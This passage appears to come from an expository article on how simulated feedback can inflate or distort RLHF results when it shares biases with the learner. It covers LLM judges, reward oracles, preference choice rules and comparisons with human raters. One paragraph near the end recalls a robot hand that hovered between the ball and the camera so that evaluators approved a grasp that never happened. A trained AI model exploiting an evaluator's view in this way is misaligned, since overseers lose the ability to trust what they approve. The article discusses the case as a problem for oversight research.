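# When simulated human feedback resembles the learner: circular results and how to check for them

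## What makes simulated feedback circular

Simulated human feedback is feedback that a program supplies in place of a person. Much of modern AI depends on training with feedback from real people, who rate a chatbot's answers, pick the better of two robot movements, correct mistakes or demonstrate a task. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means adjusting a system's behaviour so that it earns more of a numerical reward. Researchers who study such systems often use simulated feedback instead, which might come from a formula, another trained network or a large language model (LLM).

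The *learner* is the system being trained or tested. A *simulated overseer* is any program that supplies the rating, choice or behaviour a person would otherwise supply. Replacing the person can work well, but when the overseer resembles the learner, it can fail in a way that is hard to notice. The two may have learned from the same text, or rest on the same mathematical model of how people choose, and so make the same mistakes. The learner can then score well partly because it resembles the overseer, which makes the score weak evidence of how it would do with people.

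### Why researchers replace people, and where

The most obvious reason to simulate human feedback is cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last updated in November 2026, Lambert (2025) puts the price of one human preference judgement at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of a language model's judgement at less than a cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for whole training sets in *Human or Synthetic?*. A human-labelled example cost roughly $1.30, counting only annotators' pay, while a synthetic one cost one to two cents. For the task of giving helpful answers, $400 buys about 300 human-labelled examples or about 39,000 synthetic ones.

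Simulated feedback is also faster to collect. Human assessors need training, coordination and time, whereas a language model returns labels almost at once. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) count this speed among the biggest advantages of automatic evaluation. Simulation also makes experiments easier to repeat, because another laboratory can rerun the same program if it hasn't changed, but can't rehire the same people under the same conditions. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the difficulty of replicating human evaluations as one reason for building their simulator of human feedback. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights because a company can update a model behind a paid service halfway through a study.

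A simulated overseer can label the training data, play the user who interacts with the learner, or score the finished system. Banerjee and colleagues used language models for all three roles in a single study. A small model wrote the user's side of each conversation from randomly drawn character descriptions, then wrote two candidate replies. Another model compared the two replies 32 times, and the majority choice became the training label. A third model compared the trained system's answers with reference answers, which gave the *win rate*, the share of comparisons the system won.

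A learner can pick up errors from the simulated annotator that labels its training data, and errors in the simulated annotator that scores it affect the published result. If one program does both jobs, the learner is trained into habits that later raise its score. This arrangement is fairly common. For example, Dubois and colleagues used the same thirteen simulated annotators to label and to score, except that they added random noise to the training labels.

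### How a system learns from comparisons

Human feedback comes in many forms, but pairwise choices are so standard that people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences alone, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* first learns a reward function from choices between pairs of behaviours, then trains the learner on that reward. In language-model work, the first step produces a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two outputs a rater prefers.

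Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry rule. It gives each option a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

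In robot control and games, each option is usually a short clip of behaviour, and its score is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people do not judge clips this way. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the car hits the wall. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second, and they propose a rule based on regret, meaning how far each clip departs from the best available decisions.

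The same formula can also be used in reverse, to generate choices from a known reward function. Knox and colleagues call a choice rule used in this way a *preference generator*. It is a very easy way to simulate an overseer, but the choices it generates are based on the disputed assumption. If the learner relies on that assumption too, an experiment with generated choices cannot show that the assumption is wrong.

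### Circularity and infidelity

Such assumptions are an example of *inductive bias*, the assumptions from architecture, training data or model form that determine how a system generalises beyond its data. A child who has heard "walked", "jumped" and "played" will often say "goed", because the child expects verbs to be regular and none of those examples shows the past tense of "go". A second child with the same expectation would mark "goed" correct.

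*Circularity* occurs when a result is inflated or distorted because the simulated overseer shares assumptions or errors with the learner. *Infidelity* is any difference between a simulated overseer and real people, whether or not the learner shares it. So the second child's poor grammar is infidelity, and it produces circularity only when that child grades the first one. Dietz and colleagues, writing about search engines, define circularity as a feedback loop between the evaluator's assumptions and the system's design. Their extreme example uses BM25, a classic formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If a researcher declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score.

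Most cases are less blatant, and a small model shows how they work. Let u be the value that people place on an output. The learner has no access to u and works from a proxy score

p = u + c + e,

and an LLM judge scores the same output as

s = u + c + e′.

Here c is an error that the learner and the judge share, perhaps a bias toward confident prose, while e is the learner's own error and e′ is the judge's. We assume all four parts are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

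Suppose the learner picks an output with p = 3. A learner that generates fifteen outputs and keeps the best will reach about this score on average. Since u, c and e have the same distribution and add up to 3, each has an expected value of 1. People therefore value the output at 1 on average. The judge's expected score is 2, made up of 1 from u, 1 from c and 0 from its own error.

Suppose a second judge gives the score s = u + c′ + e′, where the error c′ has the same variance as c but is unrelated to the learner. This judge is exactly as accurate about people as the first, and over a random sample of outputs, both judges' scores correlate with u at about 0.58. But picking an output for its high p doesn't change the expected value of c′, so the second judge's expected score is 1, which is correct.

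| Source of the score | Correlation with u over all outputs | Expected score when p = 3 | Expected score when p = 3 and u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own proxy | 0.58 | 3 | 3 |
| One judge that shares c | 0.58 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of 100 judges that share c | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| One judge with a separate error c′ | 0.58 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of 100 judges, each with its own c′ | 0.99 | 1 | −1 |

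Researchers usually defend a simulated overseer by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure doesn't show whether the overseer inflates the learner's scores. Banerjee and colleagues report that synthetic training data did at least as well as human data at every budget they gave to both. They checked the LLM judge that did the scoring against two human annotators, both coauthors, on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them roughly as often as they agreed with each other. That is decent evidence of accuracy, but it leaves open whether the judge shares tastes with the model that labelled the synthetic data. If it does, part of the synthetic data's measured advantage would come from those shared tastes. Nothing in the study shows that this happened.

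Adding judges doesn't help either, if they share c. The average of m such judges is u + c plus the mean of m separate errors, and only that last term shrinks. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. If k judges have errors of variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k],

which never falls below ρσ² however large k becomes. By Arbuzov's calculation, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their random noise drops to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel becomes steadier without becoming much less biased. In the table, the panel of 100 that shares c even looks better on the usual validation, at 0.71 instead of 0.58, and it exaggerates exactly as much as one judge. Nor do the judges' disagreements give the problem away,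 because c moves all their scores together.

Early estimates of how much error real simulators share are high. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) attributes 58% of the error variance of six simulated survey respondents to a shared component, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) finds that nine LLM judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. Both results concern error that simulators share with each other, but inflation occurs only if the learner shares the error too. A hundred judges with the same error c′ would still give the output an expected score of 1 if the learner did not share that error.

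Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. Whether the bias distorts the results depends on whether other parts of the experiment, such as the learner, share it.

### Hidden failures and wrong rankings

A related judge can also miss the learner's failures, which is worse than inflating its score because a reader who knows about the inflation can discount it. The last column of the table shows an example. Suppose an output has p = 3 but people dislike it, with u = −1. The 4-point difference must come from c and e, about 2 points each, so the judge that shares c gives the output an expected score of +1, while the unrelated judge gives it −1. Shared errors are largest where the learner is confidently wrong, so a related judge is least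 able to flag those outputs.

Circularity can also change which method appears to win. Suppose method A is the learner above, which keeps the best of fifteen outputs by p, and people value its choice at 1.00. Method B also keeps the best of fifteen, but by a cleaner proxy, u + d, where d is a single error of variance 1 that the judge does not share. People value B's choice at about 1.23. The judge that shares c gives A an expected score of 2.00 and B 1.23, so the worse method wins. If B's error had been c instead of d, the judge would have inflated both scores but still ranked the methods correctly. The shared error makes the ranking misleading when it favours only some of the methods, rather than all of them alike.

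(None of this is overoptimization, in which a learner pushes a proxy so far that the true objective stalls or falls. Here u keeps rising with p, only at a third of the rate.)

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, produced the effect with real search systems. They used the entries to a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology, for which the organisers had relevance labels from both people and an LLM tool named Umbrela. The two sets of labels put the top 60 submitted systems in much the same order, and the rankings differed on about 8% of pairs. Clarke and Dietz then re-ranked every system's results with Umbrela's labels, as any participant could have done, and scored the new lists with both sets. The rankings now differed on 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's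 labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human ones. The order of the top five was partly reversed between the two rankings, though people had labelled only 27 queries, too few to reliably order five systems with such close scores.

The rise from 8% to 18% is the most informative of these figures because the queries and both sets of labels stayed the same, and only the relation between learner and judge changed. Re-ranking also improved the systems when measured by the human labels. A simulated overseer can therefore be useful as part of a system, but using it that way can make it an unfair measure of that system.

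Simulators can also be wrong without any circularity. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares AI agents' success with simulated users and with people in the United States. On the hardest group of tasks, the agents succeeded 0% of the time with simulated users and 30.8% of the time with people. On a group of moderate tasks, the figures were 60% and 39.0%. The simulations erred in both directions, and the underestimate on the hardest tasks is hard to explain as simulators favoring agents that resemble them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely source of error. Language models that play users keep the cooperative habits of an assistant and rarely reproduce real users' frustration or loss of interest. This makes the simulation inaccurate in any experiment, and it makes the results circular if the agent being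 tested also depends on users being patient and clear. Such dependence seems plausible for an agent with similar training but needs evidence in each case.

### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians met this problem long before language models. An inverse problem is the task of recovering a hidden cause from its measured effects, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters. A forward model computes the effects from the cause, and an inverse solver works backwards. To test a solver, researchers often invent a shape, compute the measurements it would produce, and check whether the solver recovers it. If the same model generates the data and inverts it, the data contain the same simplifications that the solver assumes, so those simplifications cause no errors in the test, although they can when the solver is used on real measurements.

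Colton and Kress named this practice the *inverse crime* in a 1992 textbook. They warned that it leads to trivial inversions and wanted the synthetic data to come from a solver with "no connection to the inverse solver". *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) says the practice can artificially lower the reconstruction error, and *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) says it can hide a method's shortcomings.

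Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, criticizes the ban using the example of locating a flat mirror from a reflected wave of a single frequency. Even when the same model is used to generate the data and to solve for the position, the equations return the true position plus infinitely many false ones, spaced half a wavelength apart. The supposedly trivial test therefore exposes a real defect and suggests a repair, which is to measure at a second frequency and keep the only position that both have in common. Wirgin also shows that a solver makes larger errors when its model differs from the one that generated the data, and takes this as a reason to keep the two models close. But this seems to be a reason to test with different models, because real measurements don't come from a model, and the error that appears when the models differ indicates the error a user will meet in practice.

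A sensible compromise is to run the same-model test first and then test with a different model. Lionheart (2003), in *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of a body from voltages at its surface, calls the same-model test a natural first step. Failure suggests a fault in the program, but success means little, so further simulated tests should use an independent forward model, or at the very least a much finer computational grid that is not a simple subdivision of the solver's own. *AdjointFlow* (2026) reports a recent test of this kind, in which a trained solver was given wave data from numerical methods less precise than the one used to generate its training data, with measurements that differed by up to 10%.

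*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* adds a familiar defence. Its experiments generated training and test data by the same process, but they were meant to compare several training objectives under equal conditions, and a different process might lower every result without changing the ranking of the objectives. The ranking did hold when the test data came from a changed process. This defence is reasonable as long as the shared model favours everything being compared equally, and methods A and B above show what happens when it does not.

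A similar circularity occurs in preference learning. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), fifty synthetic participants choose between options by a noisy Bradley-Terry-type rule, and the learner then fits a model of the same type to their choices. Success shows only that the fitting procedure can recover preferences if people choose as the rule assumes, which is still useful to know. The study also included real participants. Knox and colleagues likewise used both simulated and human choices. They first tested learning with each choice rule on preferences generated by that same rule, and the regret rule led to better behaviour than the sum-of-rewards rule. When they then collected choices from people, the regret rule predicted those choices better and led to behaviour that suited people better.

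## Reward functions standing in for human preferences in robot control

The simplest simulated overseer in preference-based reinforcement learning is a formula, called a *reward oracle*. Simulated robots usually come with a reward function written by a programmer, such as one that gives a two-legged figure points for staying upright and moving forward. Researchers can hide this formula from the learner and use it to answer the questions they would otherwise ask a person. Because they know the formula, they can also measure exactly how much reward the trained robot receives.

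### The usual experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Their learner consists of a policy, which is the rule that picks the robot's actions, and a reward model, which estimates the hidden reward. With a reward oracle, the experiment goes like this:

1. The policy moves the robot, and the program cuts the movement into clips of one or two seconds.
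2. The program selects pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and sends them to the oracle.
3. The oracle adds up the true reward earned in each clip and picks the clip with the higher sum.
4. The learner adjusts its reward model so that the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to the estimated sums, makes those choices as probable as possible.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the estimated reward, and the cycle repeats.
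6. The researchers report how much true reward the policy earns.

One of this experiment's two loops is a shared choice rule. The learner assumes that its overseer compares clips by their summed rewards, and the oracle does exactly that. The oracle never makes a mistake, while Christiano and colleagues' learner assumes that 10% of answers are random, but this mismatch only makes the learner more cautious than it needs to be. The experiment is therefore still an inverse crime, and it can't show whether people judge clips by something other than a sum.

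The other source of circularity is that the reward function that labels the clips also scores the finished policy. Suppose human raters prefer a smooth walk to a fast, jerky one, but the reward function rewards only speed. A learner that correctly picks up the raters' preference will score lower for it, whereas a learner trained by the oracle can't have this problem. Christiano and colleagues write that if a reward function generates the human's preferences, the agent ought to earn a high reward according to that function. We can only assume that people's preferences meet this condition, while an oracle's meet it by construction.

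"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared its simulated oracle with human raters. On eight simulated robot tasks, it compared training on 700 human answers with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle answers. Contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task did most of the rating, and one of the authors rated two of the tasks. Measured by the true reward, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle answers. These figures are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results average three or five runs.

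On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers clearly beat the oracle's, apparently because the raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's own score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Human answers can therefore train a learner better than the oracle's, even when the learner's performance is scored with the oracle's own formula. In Qbert, however, the learner never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

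The human runs tested only the finished method. When Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, they used only oracle answers, so the study doesn't show whether people's answers would favour the same design. They also used 900 of their own answers to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no reward formula. This task avoids both loops, but the evidence of success is a video, not a score comparable across methods.

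### Oracles that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make the oracle more human. *B-Pref* is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods, with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues considered a perfectly rational teacher unrealistic, so they built a family of simulated teachers from one formula. Let r_t be the true reward at step t of a clip that lasts H steps. Each clip gets a weighted sum

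S = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t,

and the teacher chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with βS as each clip's score. A higher β makes the choices more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which gave six teachers.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher sum |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities at β = 1 |
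| Mistake | Picks the higher sum, then flips the answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both sums fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the sums differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Compares weighted sums with γ = 0.9, so early moments count for little |

The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were even more useful than Oracle. These results are useful because a method that fails when one answer in ten is wrong will probably also fail with people.

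However, all six teachers judge clips using the true reward, which is also used to score the robot. Five of the six simply add up that reward over each clip and compare the totals. The Stoc teacher answers exactly as the learner assumes, so its poor results come from noise in its answers, not from a mismatch with the learner. More answers would average out that noise, but they would not remove a systematic difference between how people judge clips and how the formula does. Only the Myopic teacher has anything like such a difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each teacher on its own may not model real human behaviour, and suggest combining several faults in one teacher. That would make the errors more varied, but the teacher's underlying preferences would still match the true reward exactly.

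Both practices remain common. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a scripted teacher that answers from the hidden true reward in its main tests of robot learning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds *B-Pref*-style noise that alters 16% or 28% of the labels, and calls this a common way to make studies with scripted labellers more credible. Adding noise strengthens the claim that a method tolerates random errors, but adds little to the claim that it would work with people.

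### A direct comparison with human raters

The most careful test of the reward oracle is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024). They taught a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each task they trained one policy on human labels, one on oracle labels and one directly on the true reward, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Each preference-trained policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs of clips, collected in ten rounds of 100. In the human condition, 50 people rated each pair, and the majority answer became the label. More than 2,000 people took part.

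The last round of labels came at step 190,000 of 500,000, after which the policies kept training with a fixed reward model. Metcalf and colleagues report normalised returns, meaning the true reward a policy earned divided by the true reward earned at the same stage by a policy trained directly on that reward.

| Stage and source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only, human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
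| After the first round only, oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average up to the last round, oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average after the last round, oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because people and the oracle labelled the same clips. In later rounds each policy produced its own clips, so the two sets of labels covered different behaviour. The human labels did better in the first round on all three tasks, but the 1.01 for running means only that the policy did about as well as another policy that had also barely started to learn.

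Metcalf and colleagues think the perfect oracle had a weaker start than the human teachers because it turned every difference in reward, however small, into a firm preference. At the beginning the robot mostly flails, and people often called a pair of clips a tie. This explanation fits the *B-Pref* result in which the Equal teacher was more useful than the Oracle on the harder walking task.

People and the oracle gave the same first-round label on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Random slips can't explain much of this disagreement, because the majority of fifty raters would almost never be wrong if each independently erred 10% of the time, as the Mistake teacher does. The ties must account for part of the gap, and people may also have looked for different things from the formula. Running had the least agreement but also the smallest difference in early returns.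 Metcalf and colleagues reasonably conclude that policies can perform alike even when their labels don't agree closely.

The paper's abstract says that the results "justify the use of synthetic labellers" for developing preference-based methods and for testing their components. The conclusion is more guarded. It describes the gap at the end of training as especially concerning and says that results with synthetic labellers may not carry over to people, though they are likely to do so until the final round of feedback.

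The study can't support the favourable version, because Metcalf and colleagues trained only one learning method. Researchers who develop a method want to know whether it beats its rivals, and checking whether an oracle ranks methods correctly requires training at least two of them on both kinds of label. The study's results suggest how the ranking could change. If human labels become less useful as the robot improves, a method that collects most of its labels late in training could beat its rivals with an oracle but not with people. Metcalf and colleagues criticise earlier papers for trying human feedback only on the newly proposed method, but their own design can't show whether the ranking would hold with human feedback either.

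The scoring is also a problem, because it uses the oracle's formula. After the last round, the policy that learned to stand from human labels scored 0.61 and its oracle-trained counterpart scored 0.96. The gap could mean that people were poor teachers, or that they taught a somewhat different way of standing. Metcalf and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that people find it harder to choose between clips when the robot is already close to the goal. But the raters agreed with each other more as training went on, which would not be expected if they were increasingly guessing. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues also give an example in which the policy trained on human labels to walk actually runs, with both feet off the ground, and they could not tell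 whether the policy trained to run did the same. A new group of raters could have shown which explanation was right by comparing the final behaviours side by side, without seeing any scores, but the paper reports no such test.

More recent comparisons have the same limits. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score across seven datasets of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human ones. The gap was much larger on one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, and the comparison again covers a single method. In *LEMUR* (2026), the authors themselves acted as two teachers, one favoring speed and the other low effort, who gave 200 answers each, and the robot learned visibly different gaits. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility, since a teacher who knows the method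 may not answer as an ordinary user would.

### How people compare clips

The yardstick affects how to read a score, but the choice rule affects what the learner learns in the first place. The usual rule gives each clip a Bradley-Terry score equal to R, the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. Their alternative uses minus the clip's regret, its shortfall from ideal decisions, as the score. Let V(s) be the most reward that an ideal agent could still expect to collect from situation s. For a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in s₁, in a task where nothing happens by chance,

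regret = V(s₀) − [R + V(s₁)].

The regret rule therefore takes account of where the clip begins and where it leaves the robot, as well as what happens in between.

Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination. Each move earns a reward of −1, a coin earns +1, and the task ends when the van arrives. In clip A, the van moves two squares towards the destination. In clip B, it moves two squares away and lands on a coin on the second move.

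| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards, R | −2 | −1 |
| Best total from the start, V(s₀) | −5 | −5 |
| Best total from the end, V(s₁) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

The summed-reward rule gives B a 73% chance of being preferred, because B has the higher total reward. The regret rule gives A a 95% chance, because B leaves the van seven squares from its destination. A typical reward oracle would choose B every time.

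The summed-reward rule has another weakness, which standard experiments tend to hide. If every move earned 1 instead of costing 1, both sums would rise by 4, to +2 and +3, and the rule would predict exactly the same choices. But the best policy would now be to keep driving and never arrive. Under the summed-reward rule, these two reward functions cannot be told apart by comparing clips of equal length, however many comparisons are made. The regret rule can separate them because the ideal decisions change. The weakness matters only when the agent's actions can affect when an episode ends. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal what the task is. Knox and colleagues suspect that the rule's weakness is also part of the reason this practice is common. Whatever the reason, a method can do well on these tasks without being tested on the problem.

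To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. They measured fit by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a rule gives higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. The summed-reward rule scored 0.620 and the regret rule 0.573. A third rule, with separately adjustable weights for the starting position, the rewards and the final position, scored 0.548. Its weight on the final position was almost as large as its weight on the rewards, and its weight on the starting position was about half as large, so it was closer to regret than to summed reward.

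The regret rule clearly fits better than summed reward, but no rule fits very well. These losses are equivalent to giving each observed choice a probability of about 54% for summed reward, 56% for regret and 58% for the flexible rule. Assuming that some answers are purely random, as Christiano and colleagues' learner does, left all three losses unchanged to three decimal places.

The difference was much larger in the van's learned behaviour. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and ideal driving scores 1, the regret rule reached 0.999 from the first 1,437 human choices, while the summed-reward rule scored −12.7. Knox and colleagues then collected more choices to help the summed-reward rule, including pairs in which one clip ended early. With enough of the combined data, both rules led to near-ideal driving, although the regret rule did so more often from small samples. The summed-reward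 rule can therefore learn from people, but it needed more data and the right kinds of comparison. A researcher who tested only with a summed-reward oracle could easily underestimate both.

The true reward is a fairer measure here than in the Apple study because Knox and colleagues taught it to their participants in dollars, had them practise driving the van, and discarded answers from people who misunderstood the task. The participants were supposed to want what the formula rewards. This makes the score meaningful, but it also makes the experiment less like the usual use of human feedback, which is to teach goals that nobody has written down.

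In a further test with artificial choices, Knox and colleagues trained a summed-reward learner and a regret-based learner on choices generated by each rule. Each learner did best on choices generated by its own rule. When the rules were mismatched, the summed-reward learner did better with regret-based choices than the regret-based learner did with summed-reward choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the summed-reward learner given regret-based choices, a mismatch that is likely to occur in practice if people choose by regret while engineers assume they choose by summed reward. This learner mistakes the optimal advantage, a measure of how good each decision was, for the reward. The mistake may be less harmful than it sounds, because the optimal advantage is highest for the best decision in each situation.

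Changing the rule that generates the preferences doesn't remove the circularity, however. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its artificial preferences by applying the Bradley-Terry rule to the optimal advantage, and hides the underlying reward from the learner. Optimal advantage is probably closer to how people choose than summed reward is. But hiding the reward doesn't test whether people would have made those choices, and an oracle based on regret can favour a learner based on regret, just as an oracle based on summed reward favours a learner based on summed reward.

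### Teaching people to follow the rule

If people don't choose the way a learner assumes, researchers can change the learner or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again with a delivery van and a reward that participants had learned beforehand. They wanted to change only how participants turned that reward into choices.

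In the first experiment, about 40 people per group saw either each clip's summed reward or its regret next to the video. Their choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw, even without instructions to use it. This shows that choices are easy to influence, but the method can't be used in practice, because calculating either measure requires the reward that the learner is supposed to discover.

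Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people, in groups of ten, to calculate either regret or summed reward and to choose by it. Both groups followed their assigned rule significantly more closely than an untrained group did. The learned reward improved for the regret group but got worse for the summed-reward group, apparently because that rule handles constant shifts in reward poorly. People can therefore move closer to the learner's assumption while the learner gets worse at the task.

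When people learned a rule with the van and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards, training on summed reward still affected their judgments, but training on regret had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is laborious to calculate. Regret training also had less room to improve judgments, because untrained people already followed the regret rule more closely than people trained on summed reward followed the summed-reward rule.

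The simplest version changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not by more than chance could explain. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to encourage a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead. These effects need replication, since each group had only nine or ten people, but they suggest that how people choose depends partly on the question, so there may be no single human choice rule for an oracle to copy.

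This work offers a way to make the assumption shared by the simulated rater and the learner more accurate. A researcher who trains raters to choose by regret has better grounds for testing with a regret oracle. But the results then apply to raters with that training, and the researcher still has to check that the training worked. The choice between summed reward and regret matters mainly for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Most preference training of chatbots compares single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between the rules largely disappears in that case.

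### What raters believe about the robot

The regret rule assumes that people judge a decision by what an ideal agent could do next, but they may instead judge it by what this particular robot is likely to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one.

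A task with two decisions illustrates their argument. A safe first move ends the task with a reward of 0. A risky first move leads to a second decision, where one option earns 10 and the other loses 10. If the agent picks the losing option with probability q, the risky move is worth 10(1 − 2q) on average. A rater who imagines a perfect agent sets q at 0, values the risky move at 10 and prefers it. If the trained agent errs with q = 0.6, the risky move is worth −2, and the rater has taught the agent to prefer the worse move. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the ideal agent in the regret rule with the agent the rater imagines.

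One study used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether beliefs about a robot's ability affect real choices. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study therefore supports the claim that beliefs about a robot's ability can influence preferences, but it doesn't show that the influence is usually large.

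Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to test how a rater's wrong beliefs about an agent affect learning. The agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and took a random action with some fixed probability, while a simulated rater chose paths using its own estimate of that probability. When the agent acted randomly half the time, an accurate estimate led to an average return of −7.36, and assuming a perfect agent led to −8.45. But when the agent acted randomly only 10% of the time, assuming a perfect agent gave 3.11 and the accurate estimate gave 1.47. Accurate beliefs were therefore not always best, even with a rater that followed the researchers' own rule for how people form preferences. The simulation also can't show that people follow this rule, because the researchers built it into the rater. The driving study is the only evidence they offer for that claim.

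Raters can also be wrong about what the robot has already done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who saw only the video approved a grasp that never happened. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluator believes, so that the learner can attribute this approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. A reward oracle calculates its answer from the simulator's exact record of where the hand and the ball are, so the camera angle doesn't affect it. A learner that would exploit a misleading camera angle therefore has no opportunity to until a person does the rating.

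## Trained agents standing in for human teachers

In *interactive reinforcement learning*, a teacher watches an agent learn and comments on what it does. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evaluative advice, which praises or criticizes the last action, from informative advice, which suggests the next one. The agent usually also receives the task's own reward, and the teacher helps it learn faster.

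When a simulated teacher has to judge single actions, researchers often train one agent until it succeeds at the task and then use it to teach another. A reward oracle that compares pairs of clips is little help in this setting, because an action that earns nothing now may be the first step towards a large reward. An agent that has already learned the task can judge such actions.

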